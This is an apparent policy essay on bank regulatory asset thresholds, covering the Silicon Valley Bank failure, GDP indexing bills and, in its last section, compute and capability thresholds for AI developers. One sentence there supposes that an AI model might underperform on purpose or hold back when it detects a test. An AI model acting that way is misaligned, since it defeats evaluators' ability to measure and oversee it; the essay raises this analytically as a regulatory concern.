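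The answer changes if extra lending earns a steady return, as in the earlier examples where each $100 million brought in $1 million a year. Each of the four small thresholds would then affect a range of bank sizes only a quarter as wide as the single large threshold would, and would hold back those banks' growth by a quarter as much on average. Splitting the duties would cut the total lost growth by three-quarters. Whether small steps are worth the extra complexity depends on how profitable a bank's last few loans are, which can't be determined from the clustering.

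## Judging the higher threshold by the 2023 bank failures

Less than five years after Congress raised the $50 billion threshold, two banks with more than $100 billion in assets failed within three days of each other. Silicon Valley Bank, the larger of the two, had $212 billion in assets and would have faced much stricter rules under the old threshold. Its failure is the best-known evidence against the 2018 Act, but people still disagree about whether the old rules would have prevented it.

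### How the two banks failed

Silicon Valley Bank served technology and life-science start-ups and the venture capital firms that invest in them. When investors put large sums into start-ups, the start-ups deposited the money at the bank, whose assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. The FDIC normally insures $250,000 per customer, and these companies kept far more than that in their accounts. By the end of 2022, about 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured.

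The bank put much of the money into long-term government-backed bonds. These were almost certain to be repaid, but they lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) shows the paper losses growing from about $1.6 billion at the end of 2021 to $17.7 billion a year later. A bank gets its money back if it keeps such bonds until they mature, but it takes the loss if it has to sell them early to repay depositors.

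On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, a quarter of the bank's deposits, and asked for another $100 billion the day after. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March. In May the FDIC estimated that the failure would cost its insurance fund $16.1 billion.

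Signature Bank of New York failed two days later. It had grown from $43.1 billion in assets in 2017 to $118.4 billion in 2021. The FDIC found that the bank relied too heavily on uninsured deposits, lacked basic controls on liquidity and misunderstood the risk of its ties to the crypto industry, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The government guaranteed every deposit at both banks because it feared runs elsewhere.

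The dispute over the higher threshold is mostly about Silicon Valley Bank. Signature and First Republic are poor tests because neither had a holding company, so both were outside the enhanced standards even when the threshold was $50 billion. The 2018 Act did, however, free Signature from the company-run stress test.

### Six years of crossing lines

The table follows Silicon Valley Bank from the old threshold to its failure. Asset figures are approximate, and almost all of the group's assets were in the bank itself.

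| Date | Assets | Supervision and duties |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | $50 billion | The bank and its examiners start discussing a move to large-bank supervision. |
| End of 2018 | $57 billion | Congress has raised the threshold, and the Fed now starts large-bank supervision at $100 billion. |
| End of 2019 | $71 billion | The bank is still under regional-bank supervision. |
| End of 2020 | $113 billion | The bank moves to large-bank supervision two months later. |
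| June 2021 | Still growing | Its four-quarter average passes $100 billion. |
| End of 2021 | $211 billion | Capital planning rules start the next day. |
| July 2022 | Over $200 billion | Enhanced liquidity and risk-management standards start. |
| March 2023 | $212 billion at the last year-end | The bank fails. |
| 2024 | | The first Fed-run stress test would have taken place. |

Averaging accounts for only about half a year of the delay, but it helps fast-growing banks most. When its four-quarter average reaches $100 billion, a bank growing by 5% a year has about $102 billion in assets, while one that doubles in a year has about $127 billion.

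The phase-in periods mattered much more. The stress-test rules would have applied to the bank from January 2023, but it would have been tested only in even-numbered years, so its first test would have been in 2024. The result would have affected its required capital from October of that year, almost four years after it first reported more than $100 billion in assets.

A two-year phase-in adds little risk when a bank grows by 5% a year, but Silicon Valley Bank roughly tripled in size in two years. A regulator could end the phase-in early for any bank that reaches a second, higher threshold, such as $150 billion.

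Supervision lagged as well. According to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review, scheduled supervision hours for the bank fell by more than 40% from 2017 to 2020, partly because of the pandemic. The Fed planned to expand the team from about eight people to 20 once the bank joined the large-bank group, but the inspector general found that it was still adding key members in August 2022. Staff told the Federal Reserve reviewers that the sudden change had a "cliff effect". They had not increased supervision earlier partly because senior officials worried that doing so would "pull forward" large-bank rules to a bank still below $100 billion.

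### What the old rules would have required

Critics of the 2018 Act argue that the old rules would have applied to the bank sooner and exposed its weaknesses. The first claim is well supported by the Federal Reserve's analysis of which rules would have covered the bank without the Act and the tailoring rule that followed it.

| Duty | Rules in force | Old rules |
|---|---|---|
| First capital plan | April 2022 | April 2019 |
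| First Fed-run stress test | 2024 | 2020, then every year |
| Company-run stress tests | None after 2018 | Twice a year |
| Holding company's living will | None | From July 2019 |
| Full liquidity ratio | Did not apply | Would have applied |
| Losses on bonds available for sale | Left out of regulatory capital | Counted from 2021 |

The last two rows are less certain than the others. Those rules applied to companies with $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. The bank never reached $250 billion in assets, so it would have come under them only because its foreign exposure passed $10 billion in the second quarter of 2020. The Fed acknowledges that the bank might have kept its exposure below that level to avoid them. It would then have faced a lighter liquidity rule, much like the one it would probably have met.

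### Whether it would have met the liquidity ratio

The liquidity coverage ratio compares a bank's easily sold assets with the cash the rule assumes it would lose in a 30-day crisis. A bank subject to the full rule needs a ratio of at least 100%. Silicon Valley Bank could own a large bond portfolio and still fall below 100%, because the rule limits which assets count.

| Estimate | Date | Ratio | Shortfall |
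|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, full rule | December 2022 | 90.8% | $8 billion |
| Federal Reserve, full rule | February 2023 | 82.6% | $14 billion |
| Yale Program on Financial Stability, full rule | End of 2022 | 75% | $18 billion |
| Federal Reserve, lighter rule | February 2023 | 102.5% | None |

The Fed's estimates for the full rule were below 100% in every month from March 2022, with a low of 73.2% in September. The Yale estimate, which Finadium reports, was based on the bank's public accounts. The shortfalls imply that the bank had about $54 billion of qualifying assets at the end of 2022 by the Yale estimate and about $79 billion by the Fed's.

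The Bretton Woods Committee, a group that promotes international economic cooperation, cites a study by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks. The study found that the bank would have met the requirement. This matches the Fed's result for the lighter rule but not for the full one. The Fed's figures deserve the most weight because they come from detailed monthly reports that the bank filed with its supervisors.

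But meeting the ratio would not have been enough for the bank to survive the run. Russo (2023), the Republican chief economist of Congress's Joint Economic Committee, calculated that the bank would have needed a ratio of 200% to pay out $142 billion in two days. The Fed's February figures imply that a ratio of 100% would have required about $80 billion of liquid assets. That would have covered the $42 billion withdrawn on 9 March, but left only $38 billion for the $100 billion requested the next day.

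The finance professor Darrell Duffie goes further, writing that more deposits left each of the two failed banks in one day than the rule assumed would leave in a month. For Silicon Valley Bank, this seems true only if it includes the $100 billion that customers asked to withdraw on 10 March, since the $42 billion that left the day before was about half the monthly assumption. Either way, depositors could leave much faster than the rule assumed.

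However, Russo's calculation assumes that the same run would have happened under the full rule. The rule would have required the bank to publish its ratio every quarter and correct the shortfall in 2022, when it might have been able to do so without alarming anyone. The bank would also have had to test whether it could turn its liquid assets into cash. It didn't test its ability to borrow from the Fed in 2022, and it struggled to borrow during the run. But publishing a ratio of 73% could have started a run six months earlier. The full rule would have made the bank somewhat safer, but we can't tell whether that would have prevented the panic.

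### Stress tests and the missing losses

The case for stress tests is weaker. Under the old rules the Fed would have tested the bank in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but its severe scenarios for those years were recessions with short-term interest rates near zero. Rates usually fall in a recession, which makes existing bonds more valuable, so a bank with large holdings of government-backed bonds would probably have done well.

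The old rules also required the bank to design scenarios around its own risks, which the Fed thinks might have helped the bank see them. However, the managers responsible for those scenarios expected interest rates to come back down, and in 2022 they removed the bank's protection against further rises. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its review, the bank also changed its assumptions to make its risks look smaller. Managers who did that could easily have designed a test the bank would pass.

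Counting bond losses in regulatory capital would have been more direct. But the old rule covered only bonds that a bank classed as available for sale, and $15.2 billion of the bank's $17.7 billion in paper losses were on bonds classed as held to maturity. Applying the rule would have lowered its main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%, still slightly above the average for large banks.

The bank's accounts showed $15.5 billion of equity at the end of 2022. Also subtracting the losses on its held-to-maturity bonds would have left about $300 million, before tax effects. The old rule would therefore have missed most of the problem, and it would have given the bank a reason to class even more of its bonds as held to maturity.

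### What supervisors knew

Defenders of the 2018 Act put more of the blame on supervisors. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* agrees that managers and supervisors both failed, but argues that the Fed should have named inflation and its own interest-rate increases, not the 2018 changes, as the third cause.

There is plenty of evidence that supervisors acted slowly. In June 2022 the Fed's surveillance team listed the bank among those with the largest paper losses and put its holding company on a watch list. Two months later, the examiners responsible for the bank wrote that its large holdings of cash and government-backed bonds reduced its risk. They spent more than seven months drafting an enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

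A newer independent investigation reached a similar conclusion. Bowman announced its first results on 18 September in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings* (2026). The investigation found that supervisors knew, or should have known, about the bank's main vulnerabilities, according to the Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026). Bowman later said they had known for at least nine months before the failure, according to EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026). Nine months before the failure was June 2022, the month of the surveillance team's warning, which the inspector general had described in 2023.

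The headline of *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* (Campbell, 2026) indicates that some observers had doubted the investigation would be free of politics. The inspector general's earlier account makes the finding that supervisors were slow easier to believe. Bowman is now using the investigation to support a restructuring of the Fed's supervision, according to *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (EconoTimes, 2026).

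The higher threshold caused some of the delay in supervising the bank, so it shares the blame for the effects of that delay. The Fed raised the asset size at which large-bank supervision begins to match the 2018 Act, which postponed closer scrutiny of the bank by at least three years. During that time the regional team rated the bank's liquidity "strong". When the large-bank team found serious weaknesses in late 2021, it hesitated to overturn ratings that were only a few months old.

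By June 2022, though, the bank had been in the large-bank group for over a year, so the threshold does little to explain what happened next. The enhanced liquidity standards took effect in July, and the bank immediately began failing the internal stress tests they required. Critics of the Act can fairly say that applying the standards earlier might have revealed the weakness sooner. But the bank responded partly by making its assumptions less cautious, and supervisors described the shortfall as "operational" when they should have demanded immediate action.

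The Fed itself concluded that stricter requirements would probably have made the bank more resilient but "may not have prevented the firm's failure". That seems about right, because the 2018 changes delayed scrutiny and let the bank hold fewer liquid assets, but the old rules would have missed most of its bond losses, and the liquid assets they required could not have covered the run.

### What size missed

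Silicon Valley Bank was unusual in ways that its total assets didn't show. The table uses figures from the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* to compare the bank with others above $100 billion in assets, excluding the very largest. The last row compares it with the whole industry.

| Measure | Silicon Valley Bank | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured share of deposits, end of 2022 | 94% | 41% |
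| Securities as a share of assets, end of 2022 | 55% | 25% |
| Held-to-maturity share of securities, end of 2022 | 78% | 42% |
| Main capital ratio, end of 2022 | 12% | 10% |
| Growth in assets, 2018 to 2021 | 271% | 29% |

The combination of uninsured deposits and bond losses was especially dangerous. A bank with large paper losses can usually wait for its bonds to mature if its depositors are insured, because they have little reason to leave. A bank with uninsured depositors can sell bonds to repay those who leave, as long as the bonds have kept their value. Silicon Valley Bank had both large paper losses and mostly uninsured deposits. A measure that compared paper losses with capital, and gave them more weight when most deposits were uninsured, would have singled it out during 2022.

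More detailed measures aren't always better than size. Supervisors of regional banks often looked at core deposits, which exclude brokered deposits and large fixed-term deposits. Start-ups' huge checking accounts still counted as core, so the bank's funding looked stable. The bank also didn't reach $50 billion on the tailoring rule's measure of short-term wholesale funding until December 2022, and the lighter liquidity ratio this triggered would not have applied until the last quarter of 2023. The old rules would have covered the bank because of its foreign exposure, which had little to do with why it failed.

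The right measures are also easy to pick after a failure, so before using them as legal triggers, a regulator should check how many healthy banks they would have flagged. Rapid growth is less open to this objection, because the Fed had identified it as a warning sign long before 2023. The Fed's inspector general studied 35 bank failures from 2009 to 2011 and found that managers had often pursued faster growth than their controls and funding could support.

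The Federal Reserve suggests an "entrance exam", and possibly higher capital or liquidity requirements, for banks that are quickly approaching the size at which stricter supervision begins. An exam costs far less than the full set of large-bank duties, so flagging a healthy bank by mistake would do little harm. A bank could avoid the exam by growing more slowly, but slower growth would also give its managers and supervisors more time to adjust.

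## Keeping a dollar threshold in step with the economy

A bank can grow past $10 billion in assets without gaining customers or changing its business much. When house prices rise, the same families take out bigger mortgages, and when wages rise, they keep more money in their accounts. A fixed dollar threshold therefore covers banks that are smaller and smaller relative to the economy.

Suppose a bank with $6 billion in assets grows by 5% a year, as fast as the economy. It passes $10 billion in the eleventh year, although its share of the economy hasn't changed. In an earlier example, the number of banks above any size halved whenever that size doubled. With that pattern, doubling every bank's assets would also double the number of banks above $10 billion.

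Hou and Warusawitharana looked for this drift by counting holding companies at the end of 2009, 2013 and 2017. The number with $10 billion to $50 billion in assets rose substantially, mostly in the later years. They found no such rise between $50 billion and $250 billion, or above $250 billion. They suggest that larger banks may have been avoiding the thresholds, or that regulators may have been scrutinising large mergers more closely.

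Inflation and economic growth can't fully explain the increase in the number of banks above $10 billion either. They brought banks closer to the threshold, but most of the banks that crossed it did so through mergers.

### What $10 billion would be now

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index rose 44% between 2010 and 2024, from an annual average of about 218 to about 314. Over the same period, nominal gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces at current prices, rose about 94%. The Bureau of Economic Analysis put it at $15.0 trillion in 2010 and just over $29 trillion in 2024. GDP rose more than prices because the country also produced more. The table applies both increases to the original Dodd-Frank thresholds.

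| Threshold in 2010 | In 2024, adjusted for consumer prices | In 2024, adjusted for nominal GDP |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $14.4 billion | $19.4 billion |
| $50 billion | $72 billion | $97 billion |

Assuming prices have since risen by 3% a year and nominal GDP by 5%, the $10 billion threshold would be about $15 billion in 2026 if it were indexed to prices and about $21 billion if it were indexed to nominal GDP.

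The case for raising the $10 billion threshold is much stronger than the case for raising the $100 billion one. Congress has never raised the $10 billion threshold for the card-fee cap and consumer supervision, so the smallest banks it covers are now about half as large, relative to the economy, as they were in 2010.

Most of the large-bank rules now start at $100 billion, roughly where the original $50 billion threshold would be if it had been indexed to GDP. When Congress raised the threshold in 2018, nominal GDP had grown by about 37% since the Act passed, which would have justified an increase only to about $69 billion.

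### Choosing an index and a schedule

The best index depends on what the threshold is for. If the aim is to pick out banks whose failure could hurt the economy, GDP makes sense, because a bank of a given size matters less in a larger economy. If the aim is to spare small banks the fixed cost of compliance, an index of prices or wages fits better, because it tracks the cost of staff and computer systems.

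Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, prefers indexing thresholds to nominal GDP, which she called "a simple solution" in January 2026, according to Banking Dive. The FDIC indexed some of its own thresholds to consumer prices in a 2025 rule, with an adjustment every two years.

Hou and Warusawitharana point out that the government already adjusts civil fines and tax brackets for inflation. Adjusting a threshold every year has administrative costs, but adjusting it less often lets it fall behind the economy. If the economy grows by 5% a year, a threshold that is raised every five years will be about 22% too low just before each increase. The threshold can fall further behind if officials decide when to adjust it. Regulators set the trading threshold in bank capital rules at $1 billion in 1996, and it was still $1 billion in 2018.

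Indexing lets banks that avoid the threshold grow more, but they still have a reason to stay below it. Suppose a bank with $9.9 billion in assets could grow by 5% a year. Under a fixed $10 billion threshold, it would have to give up about $2.7 billion of growth over five years to stay below. If the threshold also rose by 5% a year, the bank could grow at its normal pace and never cross it. The cluster of banks just below the threshold would move up with it. If the threshold rose only every five years, a bank might also delay a planned merger until the next increase.

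A regulator could avoid having to adjust the threshold by defining it as a share of a total, such as all bank assets. The Basel score for global banks works this way. But a bank could then cross the threshold because its competitors had shrunk, which would make it harder for banks to plan ahead.

### Who can change each threshold

Congress wrote some thresholds into law and left others to the Fed.

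| Threshold | What starts there | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Card-fee cap and consumer supervision | Congress |
| $50 billion | Risk committee | Congress |
| $100 billion | Fed-run stress test | Congress |
| $100 billion | Capital planning, liquidity and reporting rules | The Fed |
| $250 billion | Automatic enhanced standards | Congress |
| $700 billion | Category II rules | The Fed |

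The Fed has been preparing to raise the thresholds it controls. In June 2026 Bowman told Congress that a proposal would come "hopefully in the near future", according to Risk.net's *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman*.

In September, Reuters reported that the Fed was considering raising the $700 billion threshold to nearly $1 trillion, and the threshold for some of the duties that start at $100 billion to about $150 billion. These details come from 证券时报's *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026), a summary of that report in the Chinese newspaper Securities Times. Three of Reuters' unnamed sources expected a formal proposal later in 2026, though it could differ from the plan they described.

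The figures are close to what indexing to GDP would give. Risk.net's *Bowman's GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%* calculates that GDP growth since the Fed last set its thresholds would raise them by 41.8%, from $100 billion to $142 billion and from $700 billion to $993 billion. Securities Times puts the top threshold lower, at about $960 billion, perhaps because it used different dates.

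By Risk.net's count, five banks would leave Category III, and Synchrony and Flagstar would be below the large-bank threshold. Flagstar, formerly New York Community Bancorp, stayed just below $50 billion in assets for years.

U.S. Bancorp, Capital One, PNC and Truist, the banks closest to $700 billion in assets, could keep growing under the plan without having to report to regulators daily or meet parts of a forthcoming capital rule. Zions and Western Alliance could pass $100 billion without taking on all the requirements that now begin at that size.

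The Fed can't move the stress test's threshold, so the test would still begin at $100 billion, while some other duties would begin at about $150 billion. Crossing $100 billion would then be less daunting for banks. The change would also help researchers find out why banks have clustered around $90 billion since the tailoring rule. If banks were avoiding the threshold, that cluster should shrink and a new one should form below $150 billion. If the pandemic caused the cluster, moving the threshold should have little effect on it.

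### The bills in Congress

Raising the other thresholds requires a new law. The House Financial Services Committee sent one such bill, the TIER Act, to the full House in February 2026. The bill, whose text is reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *TIER Act of 2025* (2025), would immediately raise the thresholds from $50 billion to $75 billion, from $100 billion to $150 billion and from $250 billion to $370 billion. Every five years from 2031, the Fed would raise these amounts in line with nominal GDP, or leave them unchanged if GDP had fallen.

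The Fed would round new amounts below $100 billion up to the next $5 billion and all others up to the next $50 billion. The table shows the first adjustment if GDP grows by 5% a year for five years, or 27.6% in total.

| Threshold under the bill | After GDP growth | After rounding up | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 billion | $95.7 billion | $100 billion | 33% |
| $150 billion | $191.4 billion | $200 billion | 33% |
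| $370 billion | $472.2 billion | $500 billion | 35% |

The bill also directs the agencies to use the same rounding in their own rules where feasible. The tailoring rule has a $75 billion threshold for short-term wholesale funding. A 41.8% increase would raise it to $106 billion, and rounding up would bring it to $150 billion, double the original.

The bill also measures GDP growth from 2025 for every adjustment, but it does not make clear which threshold that growth should be applied to. By the second adjustment, in 2036, GDP would have grown by 63% at the same pace. That increase would raise the original $150 billion threshold to $250 billion after rounding, but it would raise the $200 billion threshold set in 2031 to $350 billion, because the first five years of growth would be counted twice. Using the original threshold makes more sense, and the bill should say so explicitly.

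The TIER Act would not change the $10 billion threshold for the card-fee cap or consumer supervision, even though the evidence that banks cluster below a threshold is strongest there and that threshold has fallen furthest behind the economy's growth.

A broader bill, the Main Street Capital Access Act, has made more progress. The March version would have raised many thresholds immediately and then every five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 6955* (2026). The version that went to the House floor, the House Rules Committee's *Text of H.R. 6955, the Main Street Capital Access Act* (2026), keeps the five-year schedule but requires the first increase within a year of enactment.

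The House Financial Services Committee's *Section-by-Section* (2026) explains that the index could be either nominal GDP or consumer prices. Indexing to GDP from 2010 to 2024 would have produced thresholds about 35% higher than indexing to consumer prices. The bill also covers thresholds in agency rules and various thresholds for smaller banks and credit unions.

The House passed the bill 270 to 155 on 21 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *House advances Barr and Hill’s Main Street Capital Access Act to Senate* (2026). Williams reported in *Bank deregulatory bill passes House, goes to Senate* (2026) that it needs 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Democrats.

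Maxine Waters, the House committee's senior Democrat, had proposed limiting the bill to institutions with less than $100 billion in assets. The House debated the bill under a closed rule, which doesn't allow such amendments (House Rules Committee, *H.R. 6955*, 2026). In September, Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, was about to introduce a separate indexing bill in the Senate (Williams, *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill*, 2026).

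### The argument over automatic increases

Supporters of indexing argue that fixed thresholds catch banks Congress never meant to regulate so strictly. Bowman (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that inflation and economic growth had brought small banks under laws intended for much larger ones. The *Letter to Prudential Regulators on Indexing* (2026) adds that larger banks are moving toward stricter regulatory categories although their risk, relative to the banking system, hasn't meaningfully changed. The argument is convincing for the $10 billion threshold, but for the $100 billion threshold it depends on measuring growth from 2019, after the threshold's big increase, rather than 2010.

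Supporters also say that the thresholds slow mergers. Banks with between $50 billion and $700 billion in assets announced only 33 purchases of other banks in ten years, according to Securities Times. Seven of those were in 2025, about twice the yearly average, even though the thresholds had not changed. Other factors clearly affect mergers too, though some banks may have been expecting relief.

Critics fear that more mergers would reduce competition, worsen service and increase risk to the financial system. But the $10 billion threshold has itself encouraged banks to make large acquisitions, so raising it could remove one reason to merge.

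Americans for Financial Reform (2026), a coalition that campaigns for stricter financial rules, objects that automatic increases would let problems go unaddressed in ever larger institutions. With a GDP index, these institutions would be larger in dollars but not relative to the economy. A stronger objection is that indexing preserves any mistake in the original figure. Congress never properly explained why it chose $50 billion, and evidence from Silicon Valley Bank suggests the move to $100 billion delayed scrutiny the bank needed. A law could address this by requiring regulators to review the threshold before each increase and allowing them to block the increase.

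Public Citizen, a consumer group, blames the 2018 increase for irresponsible growth at some regional banks. Silicon Valley Bank grew mainly because start-ups deposited so much money. A further increase would make little difference to a bank growing that fast. A bank that doubles in size every year would grow from $100 billion to $150 billion in about seven months, while one that grows by 5% a year would take more than eight years. A higher threshold would therefore mostly benefit slow-growing banks, and indexing does not settle whether they need the extra rules.

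Critics of indexing also have to consider that, without it, Congress can raise a threshold faster than the economy grows. The threshold that determines which small holding companies can borrow more heavily rose from $500 million to $1 billion in 2014 and to $3 billion in 2018, and the House bill would raise it to $6 billion, 12 times the original figure. Nominal GDP grew by only about two-thirds from 2014 to 2024, so indexing it to GDP would have raised the threshold to about $830 million. But the same bill would index other thresholds while doubling this one, so indexing wouldn't necessarily stop Congress from adding its own increases.

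## Applying the bank evidence to duties triggered by AI capability

Governments have begun to set thresholds for artificial intelligence (AI) developers, and these could go out of date much faster than the $10 billion line for banks did. The European Union (EU), California and New York decide which models need extra precautions based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The two states also consider the developer's revenue. Developers set their own capability thresholds, which are levels of tested ability at which they promise extra safeguards.

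Some AI regulation already borrows from financial regulation. New York put its Department of Financial Services in charge of its AI law. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. But whether AI developers will avoid thresholds as banks do has to be inferred from how similar their incentives are, because a shared regulator or platform doesn't show it.

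### What the AI triggers require

The table summarises the legal thresholds. The EU's is 10²⁵, a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and the states' is ten times as large.

| Threshold | Status | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU: more than 10²⁵ operations | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity |
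| California: more than 10²⁶ operations | In force | Publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |
| California: more than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | In force | Also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments and report on risks from using models internally |
| New York: the same two thresholds | From 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report incidents. Developers above both lines also register and share the cost of supervision. |

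The EU threshold is a presumption that a developer can contest. Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it does if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. *Article 52* gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after the model passes the threshold, or after it becomes clear that it will. The developer can then argue that the model is, exceptionally, not dangerous enough to justify the extra duties.

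If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A developer that breaks them can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, that would be $300 million. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

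In the state laws, much more depends on revenue. A company with less than $500 million in revenue can train a very powerful model in California and publish little more than the model's release date, intended uses and contact details. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law, requires a safety framework only from "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's law, as amended and published by the New York State Senate, also limits the main fines to these large developers.

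California's lawmakers raised their revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million during drafting (California State Assembly committee analysis, 2025). New York originally defined large developers by compute, but adopted California's revenue threshold in an amendment (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*), which the governor signed in March 2026 (law firm alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The state had opened registration by November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

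Developers set their own capability thresholds. California requires each large developer to define the abilities that could make a model catastrophically dangerous, test for them and apply safeguards based on the results, but the law doesn't specify which test to use or what score is too high. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model has to contribute in one of several ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

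One developer could therefore add safeguards once a model helps a beginner follow a known recipe for a weapon, while another waits until a model can help an expert design a new one. Developers also largely choose the safeguards, which might include restricting who can use the model, protecting it better against theft or postponing its release. A developer has to follow its framework once it has published it, but can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

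### Assets, compute and tested ability

The table compares the bank threshold with the two AI measures. The bank counts come from research by Hou and Warusawitharana. The entries on how many developers are near a threshold and how fast they grow are rough judgments.

| | Bank assets | Training compute | Tested capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measures it | The bank, and examiners can check | The developer | The developer, sometimes with outside testers |
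| How continuous it is | A dollar total, reported every quarter | A running total that only rises for a given model | Separate scores on tests that change over time |
| How easily outsiders can check it | Fairly easily | Partly, if they know which chips ran and for how long | With difficulty, since they need the model and the tests |
| How many firms are near the line | About 31 within 20% of $10 billion, about five within 20% of $50 billion | Probably a handful | Probably fewer still |
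| How fast they grow | Often a few percent a year | Possibly several-fold a year | Sometimes a large jump from one model to the next |
| What stopping just short costs | Little, unless the last loans are very profitable | Little for a model slightly over the line, a lot for one far over it | A less useful model, or one that looks less capable than it is |

### How a developer could stay below a compute line

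A compute threshold resembles the $10 billion asset threshold for banks in that the duties begin all at once and the firm controls the quantity that triggers them.

The jump in duties is largest in the EU, and it varies by developer. Some developers release their models under an open-source licence, which lets anyone use and modify them for free. Below 10²⁵ operations, the EU excuses these developers from some paperwork and from appointing a representative in the EU. Above the threshold, they lose those exemptions and also take on the duties for systemic risk. Like a bank with many debit cards, an open-source developer therefore has more to lose by crossing. If developers do avoid the threshold, it would make sense to look for avoidance first among open-source developers.

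The jump in cost is smaller for developers that already do what the law requires. When it made safety frameworks compulsory, California's legislature noted that the major developers had already published them voluntarily. These companies pay only for the additional work when they cross the threshold.

Developers can control compute more precisely than banks control assets, because a bank can't stop its customers from depositing money. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need

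6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is above the EU line. With 8 trillion tokens it would need 0.96 × 10²⁵ and stay below.

Using less data would make the model a little worse. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute reduces a model's prediction errors by 11%. Cutting compute by a fifth, as in this example, would then raise errors by about 1% and save the developer a fifth of its computing bill. A developer that had planned to use 10²⁶ operations would have to cut compute by nine-tenths to reach the EU threshold, which would raise errors by about 12%. The first developer might well accept the loss if the duties were expensive, but the second probably wouldn't if its competitors were training models as large as the one it had planned.

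The low cost estimates for banks also assume that the last bit of growth is worth very little. A developer racing to release the best model may value its last bit of compute much more.

Outsiders can also estimate compute from the hardware. If a developer trains for 100 days on 20,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and keeps them 40% busy, the total is about 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations. At 35% busy, it would be about 6.0 × 10²⁵. An inspector with electricity bills and a list of chips could tell that this model was above the EU threshold and below the Californian one, but would struggle to tell whether a model was 5% above or 5% below either. The method of counting therefore matters most for models near a threshold, where avoidance is most likely. The European Commission (2025) added an annex on training compute to its guidelines.

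### When developers set and run the test

The comparison with the $10 billion line is much weaker for capability thresholds. A bank can choose to hold fewer assets, but it can't choose what counts as an asset or move the line to $12 billion. A developer with its own framework can do something close to both, because it picks the tests, decides how hard to try to bring out the model's abilities, and can revise the threshold when a model gets near it. A search only for models that stop just short of a threshold could miss this kind of avoidance entirely.

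Banks' internal stress tests are a better comparison. When Silicon Valley Bank failed its own, it responded partly by loosening the assumptions. This suggests that a regulator should look at changes to AI developers' tests as closely as at the results, though the case doesn't show that developers will behave the same way.

A low score may also understate a model's ability if the developer has arranged for it to underperform, or if the model holds back when it detects a test.

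Avoidance is also harder to distinguish from evasion when a duty depends on a capability test. A developer that used 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and reported 0.9 × 10²⁵ would be reporting falsely, like a bank hiding assets. But a developer that chose an easy test for a plausible technical reason could often rely on an exemption in both state laws, which prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempt those that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

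Outside testing would help. California requires large developers to describe how they use third parties and how much those parties were involved in assessing each model, but it doesn't require an independent tester to confirm the results. A regulator could require developers to choose their tests before training ends and give an outside group enough access to repeat them. This wouldn't eliminate judgment, but it would make it harder for a developer to choose a test after seeing the score.

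### Few developers in a fast race

Economists detected banks avoiding the $10 billion threshold by pooling hundreds of quarterly reports, but they couldn't settle whether banks also avoided the $50 billion one. An AI regulator would probably have even fewer observations. Suppose five models came within 20% of a compute threshold and all five were below it. The regulator couldn't conclude much from this, because it would happen by chance about one time in 32 if each model were equally likely to land on either side, and about one time in 13 if smaller models were more common and each had a 60% chance of being below.

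It could learn more from individual training plans. If a developer had budgeted for 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and cut the run to 0.96 × 10²⁵ after meeting with its lawyers, the reason would be fairly clear. The EU's early notification rule may create some such evidence, because a developer has to notify the Commission once it knows a model will cross the threshold. A notification followed by a smaller training run would stand out. But a developer that planned from the start to stay below the threshold would never have to notify anyone.

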